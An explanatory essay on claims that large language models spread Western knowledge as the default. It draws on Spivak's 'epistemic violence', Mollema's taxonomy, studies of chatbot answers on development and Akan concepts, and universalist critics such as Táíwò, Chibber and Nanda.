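# Epistemic colonisation through AI: how Western knowledge becomes the standard for other knowledge

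## The claim and the background it needs

Critics who speak of epistemic colonisation through AI argue that the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT treat Western knowledge as the standard and push other knowledge to the margin. A small study from South Africa illustrates the charge. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) put the same questions about development to four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot). One question was how the "developed world" differs from the "underdeveloped world". All four answers relied on the measures of mainstream development studies, such as national income, infrastructure, life expectancy and literacy. ChatGPT's answer began with a caveat about the word "underdeveloped" and then used it throughout. None of the answers mentioned the theory, which the historian Walter Rodney set out in 1972, that colonial extraction produced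 underdevelopment. Nor did any mention the economist Samir Amin or the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon.

McKenna and Tshuma object to what the answers left out. A student who asks a chatbot such a question gets a competent summary of one school of thought and learns nothing of the African scholarship that disputes it. McKenna and Tshuma call their findings suggestive rather than definitive, which seems right for a study with sixteen answers on development in all. They also accept that the models can write about African thinkers on request. The answers about the two "worlds" show the models' default, which is what they produce when the prompt names no culture, place or tradition. Two of the other three questions asked about African countries, but the answers still left out African theorists almost entirely.

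The broader claim is that AI systems built in the West carry one way of knowing to users everywhere, that other ways of knowing lose their standing as a result, and that the affected societies come to depend on foreign companies for the tools they use to look things up, write and teach. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge", and epistemic colonisation is the process by which one system of knowledge comes to dominate another until the other survives only at its margins. The idea draws on the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak's account of epistemic violence under colonial rule.

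People from several fields make the argument. In philosophy, Mollema (2025) argues in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* that models present a "view from nowhere" in which non-Western ways of knowing rank as inferior, and that this helps to erode them. McKenna and Tshuma are education researchers who worry about what universities in the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and much of Asia) are adopting. The communications scholars Couldry and Mejias (2026) defend the related idea of "data colonialism" in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*. They see colonialism as essentially the seizure of vast assets to benefit an elite, together with a mindset that justifies it, and they think the AI industry's use of other people's writing, art and land fits that description. The historian Quinn Slobodian has objected that "colonialism" is at most a loose metaphor here and distracts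 from what is ordinary capitalism.

Data colonialism and epistemic colonisation are easily confused, but they involve conflicting complaints about what companies collect. Couldry objects that companies take everything they can find, while critics concerned about marginal knowledge often object that companies have taken too little of it. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation and a fellow at Queen's University, told Axios for *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* that Indigenous communities keep some of their knowledge private on purpose. Adding that knowledge to training data would harm those communities further.

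How much this matters depends partly on how many people use the systems. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, but acknowledges in its own study that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can produce duplicates, as Radar Digital noted in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Microsoft, which estimates use by country, put the share of the world's working-age people who use AI at 18.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The average was 28.8 per cent in the Global North and 16.2 per cent in the Global South, and the gap had widened. So the regions whose knowledge is supposedly most at risk currently use these systems least. But use is rising in nearly every economy, and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes part of the fast growth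 in Asia to models' improvement in Asian languages. That improvement addresses the complaint about poor coverage, but it also exposes more people to whatever defaults the models have.

### How a large language model is made and used

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one in stages, and critics have concerns about each stage.

A developer starts by gathering huge quantities of text from web pages, books, articles and transcripts. One of the largest public sources, Common Crawl, holds more than 300 billion web pages from 18 years, and 44 per cent of its content is in English, according to *Holes in the web*, an Aeon essay by a Cornell University researcher. Developers cannot collect anything that nobody has written down or digitised.

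Next the model learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It adjusts the model's parameters (its billions of internal numbers) to reduce this penalty.

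An example in the Aeon essay shows how prediction training affects minority views. Suppose the training text names pizza as the favourite food in 60 per cent of cases, pasta in 30 per cent and biryani in 10 per cent. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities gets an average penalty of about 0.90, while one that puts 90 per cent on pizza and splits the rest evenly gets about 1.26. Prediction training therefore pulls the model towards the proportions in the text, which keeps biryani as a rare answer. The essay's author reports that in practice models give the most common answer more often than it appears in the text, and attributes this to the prediction objective. But a model that exaggerates the majority does worse at prediction, so the later stages of training are the likelier source of the excess.

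The most important of those later stages is post-training. A model that has only been trained to predict text may well continue a question with more questions, because text on the web often does. To turn it into an assistant, the developer has people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, then adjusts the model to produce similar answers. Developers also use written principles, and automatic rewards for tasks whose results a computer can check. At this stage, somebody has to decide what a good answer is. Companies usually outsource the labelling and rating, often for poor pay, as the London policy institute Chatham House has pointed out, but they provide the instructions that the raters follow.

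Developers test models throughout development on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and answers. They use the scores to help decide what to change and what to release. If no benchmark covers a subject, a model can get worse at it without anyone noticing.

The company usually runs the finished model on its own servers. It adds standing instructions that users do not see and chooses settings that control how often the model picks a less likely word. Users reach the model through a chatbot, the summaries at the top of search results, or another company's product. Many chatbots also search the web as they answer, which fills some gaps in the training text, but only with what is on the web. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download to run the model without the developer's servers.

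McKenna and Tshuma borrow from the researchers Suresh and Guttag a list of seven kinds of bias that can arise along this route:

- inequalities already present in society
- groups that the data under-represent
- a mismatch between the data and the way people label and use them
- generalisation across groups that differ
- training that favours some patterns over others
- tests on unrepresentative data
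- use for something the model does not suit

Only the under-representation of some groups is a matter of missing text. More text would leave most of the others where they are.

### Western knowledge and local knowledge

The critics use "Western knowledge system" to mean, roughly, knowledge that is written down, vetted by universities, journals and professional bodies, and circulated largely in English. The term refers to institutions at least as much as to a region. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), a paper on choosing and defining specialist terms, describes models as favouring the dominant scientific paradigms of institutions in the Global North. The Aeon essay draws on the Italian philosopher Antonio Gramsci's idea that power works partly through everyday beliefs. It argues that ways of knowing with Western roots have come to be seen as objective and universal,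 and that people who rely on them no longer notice that they have a particular origin.

Local knowledge is what a particular community knows, passes on, often orally or through practice, and judges by its own tests. One example is the knowledge of the Neeruganti community of Bengaluru, in southern India. For centuries such communities managed the cascading lakes that supplied the city. They controlled the flow of water, cleared the channels and advised farmers which crops to grow, depending on the rains. Dams and borewells then took over supplying the city, and the Neerugantis lost their role. People now trying to restore the lakes often go to Neeruganti elders for advice, because the elders' knowledge is oral, exists only in their own language and is mostly absent from digital sources.

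The essay's author also tells a more awkward story. The author's father had a tumour on his tongue that showed signs of malignancy. Instead of having the surgery his doctors recommended, he took a herbal preparation from a practitioner of Siddha, a traditional medicine, and after some months the tumour disappeared. The author finds it hard to believe that the herbs worked, and a single recovery cannot show that they did. The lakes are easier to judge, because everyone can see when a failed water system leaves a city dry or flooded. "Local" describes how people hold and pass on knowledge, but neither that label nor "Western" guarantees that the knowledge is right.

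Both labels are open to dispute, and cases that fit neither are easy to find. Rodney was a Guyanese historian who wrote in English and taught in universities. His work is written and institutional, yet it is what McKenna and Tshuma found missing. Hindi counts as a "low-resource" language in computing, meaning one with little digital text, although hundreds of millions of people speak it. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) makes much the same argument about disability, where the people whose knowledge is marginalized may well be inside Western universities. The process that critics describe favours whatever is common in the data and in the developers' judgement. Much of that is Western, but plenty of Western knowledge is not common, and some people doubt that "Western" names a single system.

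### The argument in five links

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some knowledge is scarcely in the data. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) contrasts Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers and very little presence on the platforms that supply training text, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large one.
2. Training and testing turn the majority view into the default and the measure. The common answer becomes the one a model gives when nobody asks for another, and benchmarks then reward models for giving it.
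3. Models' answers show this. The answers on development are one case. The Cornell professor Aditya Vashistha gave Axios another: models often describe all Indian food as rich, aromatic and spicy, although regional cuisines differ in which spices they use and how much.
4. Use changes how people write, think and record. People carry a model's framing into their own work, some of that work goes online, and later models learn from it.
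5. The societies affected cannot correct the problem, because they depend on suppliers abroad for the technology.

Each link can hold or fail separately, so each needs its own evidence. McKenna and Tshuma suggest that Rodney is absent because his tradition appears too rarely in the training text to surface, which is link 1. But they did not examine any training data, and they report that the models can write about African thinkers when asked. It is at least as plausible that the text is there and that post-training favours the mainstream summary, which is link 2. Adding African scholarship to the data would address the first problem but might do very little about the second.

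Link 3 is the easiest to study, because anyone with an internet connection can question a chatbot. But it does not establish link 4, because a lopsided answer has little effect on a reader who ignores it or looks elsewhere. The Aeon essay cites a study in which Google users in the United States were less likely to click on search results when an AI summary appeared alongside them. That is decent evidence of a change in browsing, but it would take research on people over time to find out whether anyone in Tamil Nadu has stopped consulting a Siddha practitioner because of a chatbot.

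The word "colonisation" depends heavily on links 4 and 5. If only the first three held, the world would have a biased reference work that people could disregard or replace, which is a real but familiar fault. Link 5 is also the most clearly economic and political. A country could run its own model without foreign suppliers and still get the same defaults by training it on the same web text. A foreign company could also serve a small language well, leaving its speakers dependent but not misrepresented. Chatham House warns of dependency on tools that outsiders build for their own purposes, but it also describes African groups, including the Masakhane Research Foundation, that already do their own language research.

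## Spivak's epistemic violence and the idea of epistemic colonisation

Spivak's own term is epistemic violence, which she developed to write about French philosophy and British India. *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (Spivak, 1988) starts from a published conversation between the French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze. They held that oppressed people understand their own situation and can speak for themselves, so intellectuals need not speak for them. Spivak thought this far too simple. She argued that the two philosophers had left the colonies out of their account of power, and that they talked as if they merely passed on what prisoners and workers said, when they were choosing whom to quote and how to interpret it.

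Spivak still builds on Foucault. His term "episteme" means the framework a society uses to separate statements that could count as scientific from those that could not. This sorting comes before any test of truth, because nobody tests a claim that has failed to qualify. Epistemic violence is the complete overhaul of such a framework. Foucault found one in the redefinition of sanity in Europe at the end of the eighteenth century, and Spivak asks whether a matching overhaul in the colonies was part of the same history. She also adopts his idea of subjugated knowledges, which people in authority have "disqualified as inadequate to their task".

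Spivak's stated aim is to explain how one account of reality "was established as the normative one", and she does not promise to recover "the way things really were". An account can become the norm whether or not it is true, so a reader can accept her explanation of how colonial knowledge gained its position and still think that parts of that knowledge were correct. Similarly, showing that chatbots treat mainstream economics as the standard would not show that it is wrong.

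### What codification did to Hindu law

Her main example is the British codification of Hindu law. She calls her account of it a schematic summary, and she warns that India cannot stand for every colonised country. At the end of the eighteenth century, according to Spivak, Hindu law (so far as it was one system at all) worked through four kinds of text, which differed in how they used memory:

- *sruti*, what people had heard, which meant revelation
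- *smriti*, what they remembered
- *sastra*, what they had learned from someone else
- *vyavahara*, what they performed in dealings with one another

The four categories fitted together loosely. What people had heard and what they remembered could have different origins. Anyone who invoked *sruti* was technically reciting the original revelation and so reopening it. Learning and performance overlapped. In a given case, even legal experts could not be certain whether the categories described the body of the law or four ways of settling a dispute.

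A code has to settle that question by stating the law in a form that a judge can apply to the next case. In Spivak's account, codification imposed a "binary vision" on a practice that had many forms and no fixed boundary. She does not name the two terms, but her later discussion of widow-burning suggests that they are lawful and unlawful. On that reading, officials could now ask whether Hindu law allowed any given custom and expect a yes or a no. Codification changed what kind of thing the law was and who had the authority to say what it required, even if every old text survived word for word.

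Education played a related role, and the best-known document is the 1835 *Minute on Indian Education* by the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay. It proposed to form a class of "interpreters between us and the millions whom we govern", Indian by descent and English in taste, opinions, morals and intellect. Macaulay evidently assumed that the local languages conveyed little knowledge, and he wanted this class to enrich them with Western scientific terms until they were fit to convey knowledge to the population.

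Scholarship played the least obvious part, because many of the scholars admired what they studied. The Asiatic Society of Bengal dates from 1784 and Oxford's Indian Institute from 1883. Arthur Berriedale Keith, a leading Sanskritist, also edited volumes of documents on British colonial policy. As the academic discipline grew, it separated from the living tradition of Sanskrit learning, which became an "alternative" in its own country. Meanwhile, a version of history developed in which the ancient Brahmans had wanted what the British wanted. In 1925 the Indian Sanskritist Haraprasad Shastri wrote that the Brahmans had preserved Hindu society by putting everything in writing and making it more and more rigid. Spivak quotes this because it shows an Indian expert giving codification an Indian precedent. This part of her essay explains how an account can become the norm without anyone having to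 defend it against a rival. She cites no court cases here, so it does not settle how much ordinary legal practice changed.

### Speaking for people and depicting them

The English word "represent" can mean both *vertreten*, to speak or act for someone, as a member of parliament does, and *darstellen*, to depict, as a painter or a historian does. Spivak likens the difference to that between a proxy and a portrait. Her example comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that the small peasants of nineteenth-century France "cannot represent themselves; they must be represented". Millions of families lived in similar conditions, so an observer could describe them as a class, but they had no shared organisation through which to act as one. Louis Napoleon became their proxy and their master. Someone who describes a group well can end up speaking for it, which is hardest to notice when they claim only to be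 reporting.

In the debate over widow-burning, many people described the widows and spoke for them. The practice, which the British called *suttee* or *sati*, was never universal among Hindus, and the British abolished it in 1829. Spivak reduces the argument to two sentences, the colonial "White men are saving brown women from brown men" and the nativist answer, "The women actually wanted to die".

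Each side had its own idea of a free choice. Under the ritual rules, a widow who had decided to die and then turned back owed a penance, whereas the British police officer supervising the burning thought a widow who let others dissuade her had shown real freedom. British officials had spent years consulting learned Brahmans about whether the practice was lawful, but the regulation that banned it did not mention this collaboration. Spivak does not excuse the Hindu authorities either. The verse from the *Rg-Veda* that the jurist Raghunandana cited in support of the practice addresses women whose husbands are alive. In Bengal widows could inherit property, which gave relatives a motive to pressure them to die. Spivak considers the abolition admirable in itself, but she objects that the widows' own testimony is missing. The East India Company's police reports record little more than their names,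 badly misspelt.

Spivak takes the word "subaltern" from Gramsci and uses it for people so far outside the structures of power that nobody counts what they say as speech. "Can the Subaltern Speak?" ends with Bhuvaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926. A group in the armed struggle for independence had assigned her an assassination that she could not bring herself to carry out. She expected people to blame her death on an illicit pregnancy, so she waited until she was menstruating. Her nieces still attributed it to an illicit love affair, and the essay concludes that "the subaltern cannot speak".

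In *A Critique of Postcolonial Reason*, Spivak (1999) took this back, calling it "an inadvisable remark" made in despair. She noted that Bhaduri was middle class and not a "true" subaltern. Abena Busia had objected that if Spivak could read the case, then Bhaduri had in some way spoken. Spivak agreed, since all speech depends on someone else to interpret it, but she would not equate a scholar's reading many years later with the subaltern speaking. She attributed this particular silence to the more emancipated women of Bhaduri's own family rather than to colonial officials.

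### Mollema's epistemic colonisation

The phrase "epistemic colonisation" entered the AI debate through sources other than Spivak. Mollema uses it but does not list Spivak among his references. He draws on Fricker, Santos and African philosophers, including Kwasi Wiredu, who wrote about the effects of imposed languages on African thought. Other writers have coined related terms, such as "epistemic subordination", which Abiri and Towfigh (2026) use as their title. By contrast, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli sees "implicit epistemic colonialism" in the belief that the abstract techniques behind AI belong only to the modern West.

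Mollema treats epistemic colonisation as a background condition. By this he means a set of inequalities that is not itself an injustice to anyone as a knower but makes such injustices possible, as sexism makes it possible for a court to disbelieve a woman. Here the inequality is between bodies of knowledge. He admits that he uses the word "colonisation" quasi-metaphorically, and he describes three aspects of the condition:

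- Models inherit Western habits of thought. Given "bread", "lettuce" and "oven", ChatGPT tends to pair the two foods, whereas people in many non-Western countries tend to pair the bread with the oven that bakes it.
- Colonial rule had already imposed its concepts on the societies concerned. The Nigerian philosopher Uchenna Okeja calls this a "conceptual adjustment program".
- Models present their answers as objective, which lowers the standing of any answer that conflicts with them.

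Mollema uses the term "generative hermeneutical erasure" for the injustice that can follow, where "hermeneutical" means "to do with interpretation". He borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared some certainties to hinges that have to stay put so that questions and doubts can turn. A concept can be a hinge too. Before women had the concept of sexual harassment, they struggled to say what was wrong with what men had done to them. Mollema describes how a community can end up with the same difficulty by losing a concept it already has. Its members take more and more of their questions to a model that answers in other terms, and the concept gradually drops out of use.

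His main example is the Akan people of Ghana, who explain everyday matters with concepts that have no direct Western equivalent:

- *okra*, which gives life to the body
- *sunsum*, the activating principle in a person
- *mogya*, blood, understood as the social nature of a human being
- *ntoro*, a spiritual and genetic inheritance from the father

In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social beings and how fatherhood shapes children. The answers mentioned none of the four Akan concepts. He accepts that a model can define the words on request and does not think it should answer in Akan terms by default. But he argues that users who never ask about these concepts will not encounter them.

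This is thin evidence, and Mollema himself calls the example hypothetical. His questions are in English and don't indicate who is asking, and an answer about biology would be useful to most people who might type them. Asking them in Twi, an Akan language, or mentioning that the user lives in Kumasi would be a better test. Even then, the test would cover only the model's answers, while the erasure would consist of Akan speakers using *okra* less, which he presents as a possibility. In another of his examples, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refused to tell reporters who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. That is a real case of withheld knowledge, but DeepSeek is not Western, and a refusal is a different mechanism from a concept being rare in the training data.

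Mollema considers the objection that cultures overlap, so a model trained mostly on Western text still contains much of what everybody else knows. For example, drivers everywhere know what to do when the fuel gauge reads "E", and people everywhere take an umbrella when it looks like rain. Mollema replies that the overlap is part of the problem. Shared knowledge is common in the data, so models reinforce it and push aside whatever is unique to one culture, which is rare. He never claimed that one culture would eclipse another completely. The reply is a good one, since the Akan case is about concepts that do not overlap, but it narrows the claim from the loss of a way of knowing to the loss of its most distinctive parts. A community with its own schools, elders and radio stations may also keep those parts in use regardless of what chatbots produce.

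### Related terms and how they differ

Writers on AI often use several of these terms in the same paragraph, but each needs different evidence.

Fricker defines hermeneutical injustice as the wrong of lacking shared concepts for making sense of one's own experience. The Akan case does not yet meet that definition, because Akan speakers have the concepts. It would if the concepts disappeared. It might also if an Akan patient had to explain an illness to a clinic whose software did not include those concepts, because Fricker also covers experiences that a society as a whole fails to understand.

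The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos uses the term epistemicide for the destruction of a people's knowledge system. Epistemic violence can stop short of that, as it did with Sanskrit learning, which lost standing but survived. In *AI and the Epistemologies of the South*, Santos (2024) accepts science alongside indigenous knowledge. He says he needs the first to go to the moon and the second to understand the biodiversity of a rainforest, and that each has its own criteria of validity. To establish epistemicide by AI, researchers would have to find people who can no longer practise or pass on what they knew, and show that AI was a cause.

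Coloniality, the broadest of the terms, comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano and covers the hierarchies of power and knowledge that outlast colonial rule. He described a "colonial matrix of power" with four connected domains: the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge together with people's sense of themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, Muldoon and Wu (2023) apply mainly the economic and knowledge domains to AI. For the economy, they cite Kenyan workers who filtered descriptions of abuse and murder for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama. The workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. For knowledge, they argue that the industry's talk of general and neutral AI repeats an old European claim to universal validity.

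In Quijano's analysis, that older claim cast Europeans as the knowers and everyone else as objects of knowledge. McKenna and Tshuma argue similarly that chatbots treat African scholars as objects of development theory and overlook them as its authors. However, economic and epistemic domination can occur separately. OpenAI could pay Kenyan raters well and still instruct them to prefer one school of thought. Muldoon and Wu also caution against treating everything Western as bad. They add that China, which European powers once exploited, now pursues its own expansion.

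The last term, generative epistemic injustice, needs no colonial history at all. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, extend Fricker's work to four kinds of case:

- A model repeats prejudiced claims from its training data. When testers asked for it, ChatGPT wrote that grieving parents after the 2018 Parkland school shooting were hired actors.
- People use a model to fabricate such claims, as users of the forum 4chan did when they made racist images with Microsoft's image generator.
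- A model misportrays a group. The image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors the same broad American grin.
- A model gives some groups different information. Asked about an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants, GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language.

The Parkland parents were Americans, and other Americans had invented the story about them. Kay and colleagues cite Spivak, but they count women, the working class and citizens of "third world" countries as subaltern, a much broader use of the term than Spivak allows. She wrote in 1999 that being postcolonial or belonging to an ethnic minority does not make a person subaltern.

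### How far the comparison with codification holds

Several features of codification have counterparts in AI, including the need for fixed, written knowledge. Administrators needed Hindu law settled in writing, and developers need knowledge as text in an identifiable language. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* traces the developers' requirement to missionaries, who treated languages as separate objects. International codes later gave each language a fixed identity, and developers of language technology adopted the scheme. A chatbot's answer is less fixed than a statute, however, because it changes with the wording of the question and a user who dislikes it can ask again.

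Ranking carries over to AI more directly, since a model gives its default answer first and other answers only when someone asks for them. Translation into another scheme also carries over more directly, and even a critic can find it hard to avoid. The account of *ntoro* that Mollema quotes calls it "spiritual-genetic", which explains an Akan idea with a word from Western biology. The British did something similar with *sati*, which Spivak points out means "good wife", when they made it the name for the burning of widows.

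The closest parallel between Spivak's account and AI may be the erasure of contributors, which critics seldom mention. The final regulation on widow-burning contained no trace of the Brahmans whom officials had consulted. Similarly, a finished model contains no credit for the people who labelled its data and corrected its answers, many of them in the Global South. Mollema counts this as an injustice in its own right, because the work involves judgement about truth and clarity. The missing credit also hides from users that people made choices in shaping the model.

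The differences are at least as large. Courts and police enforced codified law, which determined what people could inherit and what they could be imprisoned for, whereas a chatbot's answer about fatherhood binds nobody. The comparison becomes stronger when an institution makes a model compulsory, for example if a ministry used one to assess claims or a school system taught from one, because the institution then enforces the model's answers.

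The intent also differs, since Macaulay planned to change what Indians thought and no AI company has announced anything similar. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* attributes the process to the probabilistic logic of the models and contrasts this with explicit institutional mechanisms. This contrast is too strong, because companies write the instructions that raters follow. But they write them to get answers that customers will like, and any damage to Akan concepts is a side effect. This difference in intent matters less for Spivak, who described the colonial project as "remotely orchestrated, far-flung, and heterogeneous", which leaves room for many people with no common plan. Some of the critics whom Axios describes say that the profits also go elsewhere, to AI companies instead of a conquering nation.

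In *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, Mollema (2024) starts from a standard definition of colonialism as domination, cultural imposition and exploitation. AI fits this definition only in part. The wages in Nairobi are reasonable evidence of exploitation, but cultural imposition is the point in dispute. Domination, in the sense of preventing a group from governing itself, is hard to find where people can close the program. In the later taxonomy, Mollema concedes that AI is not literally colonialism, which he regards as intentional and institutional. He instead calls it a case of coloniality, a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.

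### Would including more voices answer Spivak?

Adding the missing knowledge to the models would fix some of the gaps. For example, a chatbot that leaves Rodney out of an answer about underdevelopment could include him, because his work is already in print. Spivak's argument does not rule this out.

The widows are a harder case. Suppose a developer trained a model on the complete archive of the *sati* debate and instructed it to present every side fairly. The model might set out the administrators' and nativists' cases very well, and the balance would make its answer look complete. But the answer would include nothing from a widow, because the archive contains almost nothing from them. If a user asked the model to speak as a widow, it would produce a fluent monologue built from what other people had written about her, so a portrait of her would be serving as her proxy. The monologue would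 also repeat what Spivak objected to in Foucault and Deleuze, because it would hide whoever chose the sources and wrote the instructions.

Bhaduri's story raises a different difficulty. According to the 1999 version, a letter she had left for her elder sister revealed the truth, but her nieces kept telling the story about a love affair. The correct account was on record but did not replace the usual one, as is also the case for the African thinkers in McKenna and Tshuma's study.

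Spivak's critique is compatible with inclusion. In the original essay she insisted that intellectuals cannot solve the problem by refusing to represent anyone. In 1999 she went further and wrote that a line of communication between subaltern people and public institutions is "absolutely to be desired", and that only "romantic purists" would want to preserve subalternity. She asks for communication that runs both ways. Scraping a community's songs into a training set does not provide this, because the singers cannot correct what the model then generates about them.

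Santos is more willing to see communities stay out. AI cannot use oral knowledge that nobody has recorded, and he suggests that groups who have been silenced could choose to remain silent, though he admits this would bring further discrimination. He also describes an attempt to take part on other terms, the language platform Papa Reo from the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media. Its makers build speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and decide under Māori custom who may use the recordings. Santos doubts that a project can pursue such aims for long with tools that others designed for the opposite purpose.

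## Whether a common standard of knowledge is a wrong

To call the process behind epistemic colonisation a wrong, critics must assume that measuring people's knowledge by another system's standard wrongs them, but they seldom state this assumption.

Taken strictly, the premise that every standard holds only inside the system it comes from rules out too much. A Ghanaian pharmacologist who ran a clinical trial of an Akan herbal remedy would wrong the Akan even if the remedy passed. The premise also undermines itself, because the standard by which colonial rule was unjust would hold only inside its own system too, and a colonial official who never accepted that standard could ignore it. Most critics think colonial rule was wrong whatever the official believed, so they need at least one standard that applies across systems.

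Milder versions of the charge are easier to defend. On these, the wrong lies in using a standard that does not fit the question, applying it to some people and not others, or acting on the result without hearing from those it affects. It is less clear whether a judgement can wrong anyone before somebody acts on it. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) discusses the case of Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours. The American program COMPAS scored her risk of reoffending at 8, and gave a 3 to a white man whose record included two armed robberies. One of the two authors thinks the score itself wronged Borden, while the other does not think it would have if nobody had used it or made it known. They say that the arguments rest mostly on personal intuition. Intuition is even less help in judging a chatbot that leaves out the Akan concept of *okra*, since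 the chatbot has not judged any particular person. The charge is stronger when a clinic, court or school acts on what a model produces.

### The universalist case

Universalists start from the premise that a claim's origin does not settle whether it is true. The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote contemptuously about Black people. *Constructing the Universal* (2021) quotes the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who thought an African needs "considerable maturity" to consider that contempt and Hume's philosophy impartially. Wiredu evidently was able to do this, because he later used Hume's point that the argument from design could prove only a designer, not a creator who made the world from nothing. The Akan God is a designer who did not make the world from nothing.

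Science has many origins, so someone who rejects it as Western is accepting a Eurocentric account of its history. The decimal numerals, for example, came to Europe from India through Arabic writers. Raina, in *Postcolonial Theory of Science and Other Knowledge Forms*, describes how historians who study the circulation of knowledge between Europe and other regions struggled to drop Eurocentric accounts of it.

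The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes the case from within African philosophy. In *Against Decolonisation*, Táíwò (2022) separates two meanings of decolonisation. He accepts the first, in which a colony becomes self-governing, but rejects the second, in which a former colony must give up everything that keeps "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past". He acknowledges the damage colonialism did. When he was at school in Ibadan, pupils from Cotonou, in what is now Benin, came to stay for a week. The hosts practised their French and the guests their English, and they discovered only on the last evening that most of them were Yorùbá.

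What he objects to is the neglect of what Africans have done with foreign things. King Sunny Adé's band plays jùjú, a Yorùbá genre, on instruments that include electric guitars. When Wole Soyinka received the Nobel Prize in 1986, he chose music by Fela Sowande, a Nigerian who set West African tunes for string orchestra. Sowande rejected what he called "apartheid in art", the expectation that musicians keep to their own traditional forms. Before anyone decolonises something, Táíwò wants them to answer four questions:

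- Did colonialism create it, or only influence it?
- Which colonialism? Settlers ruled some African colonies, while in others the colonial power mainly extracted wealth.
- Has it lasted because people chose to keep it?
- If it does have a colonial origin, does that still matter? African anthropologists use a discipline with colonial roots to study their own societies.

The third question is awkward for critics of AI. If a student in Lagos drafts essays in English with ChatGPT, critics would have to find out whether the student is living with the results of colonial schooling or has decided that English is useful.

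Vivek Chibber, a left-wing sociologist at New York University, defends universal categories. In *How Does the Subaltern Speak?*, an interview with Jonah Birch for *Jacobin*, Chibber (2013) presents postcolonial theory as a break with about 150 years of left-wing thought. He says earlier left-wing movements did not reject the scientific ethos or deny that categories such as capital, democracy and objectivity could be used outside Europe. In an argument he describes as typical, a theorist notes that Indian workers pray at work and Indian capitalists consult astrologers, and concludes that the abstract categories do not fit. The conclusion does not follow, because "capitalist" describes only how someone makes money.

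Critics reply that Chibber took one group of historians of South Asia to stand for all of postcolonial theory and left out the many anticolonial thinkers who were Marxists. Walter Rodney was one of them. His account of underdevelopment, which the chatbots in McKenna and Tshuma's study omitted, uses the same economic categories for Africa and Europe. It offers an explanation of the same facts that mainstream economists try to explain, so the complaint that it was left out of the comparison does not depend on the premise that a common standard is wrong.

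Meera Nanda, who writes on science in India, worries that the Hindu Right benefits when people give up common standards of knowledge. In *Decolonising Ourselves Into a Hindu Rashtra* ("Hindu Rashtra" means Hindu nation), Nanda (2025) argues that left-wing attacks on the "epistemic violence" of Western rationality give the Hindu Right its vocabulary for "decolonizing the Hindu mind". In an earlier essay, *Making science sacred*, she finds the same overlap between theories of alternative sciences and nationalist arguments for "Vedic science". Butterflies and Wheels' *Postmodernism, Hindu Nationalism and 'Vedic Science'* describes one example, a guide for British schools that advised teachers to present the Vedas as books containing "many true scientific facts" that modern physics and biology had since confirmed.

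Nanda's evidence shows a shared vocabulary more clearly than influence. By her own account, the project goes back to Indian nationalists of the late nineteenth century, long before postcolonial theory. The school guide also claims that the Vedas meet the scientific standard, rather than rejecting that standard. But her warning about power holds wherever a tradition favours the people who speak for it. If nobody may judge a tradition by an outside standard, its dissenters lose one way to challenge it. Spivak avoided this mistake by criticising both the Hindu authorities and the British over widow-burning.

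### What decolonial writers reply

One reply is that much of what Europeans called universal was not universal. Hegel placed Africa outside history, and Heidegger, quoted in *Constructing the Universal*, wrote that "philosophy is Greek in its nature". This is a good reason to distrust the people who have announced universal standards, but not to do without such standards. The philosopher Ato Sekyi-Otu, whom Táíwò quotes with approval, says that giving up universalism because of its imperial versions would be "the last word of the imperial act".

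Táíwò himself has complained about the uneven use of common standards. In the 1990s he pointed out that American academics had paid little attention to the Senegalese scholar Cheikh Anta Diop, who argued that ancient Egypt was an African civilisation. When Martin Bernal, a white scholar, published *Black Athena* on a similar theme in 1987, academics produced a large literature to refute him, though few had thought Diop worth refuting. This matches the disqualification that Spivak took from Foucault, in which a claim is dismissed before anyone tests it. The remedy would have been to apply the ordinary tests of history to Diop's work.

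In another reply, *Decolonise Philosophy* (2017) argues that some ideas seem necessary only because everyone nearby shares them, and that other conceptual schemes can expose such ideas by showing that people get along without them. Universalists have reason to welcome this, because if there is one truth to find, losing a set of concepts means losing a source of hypotheses and objections.

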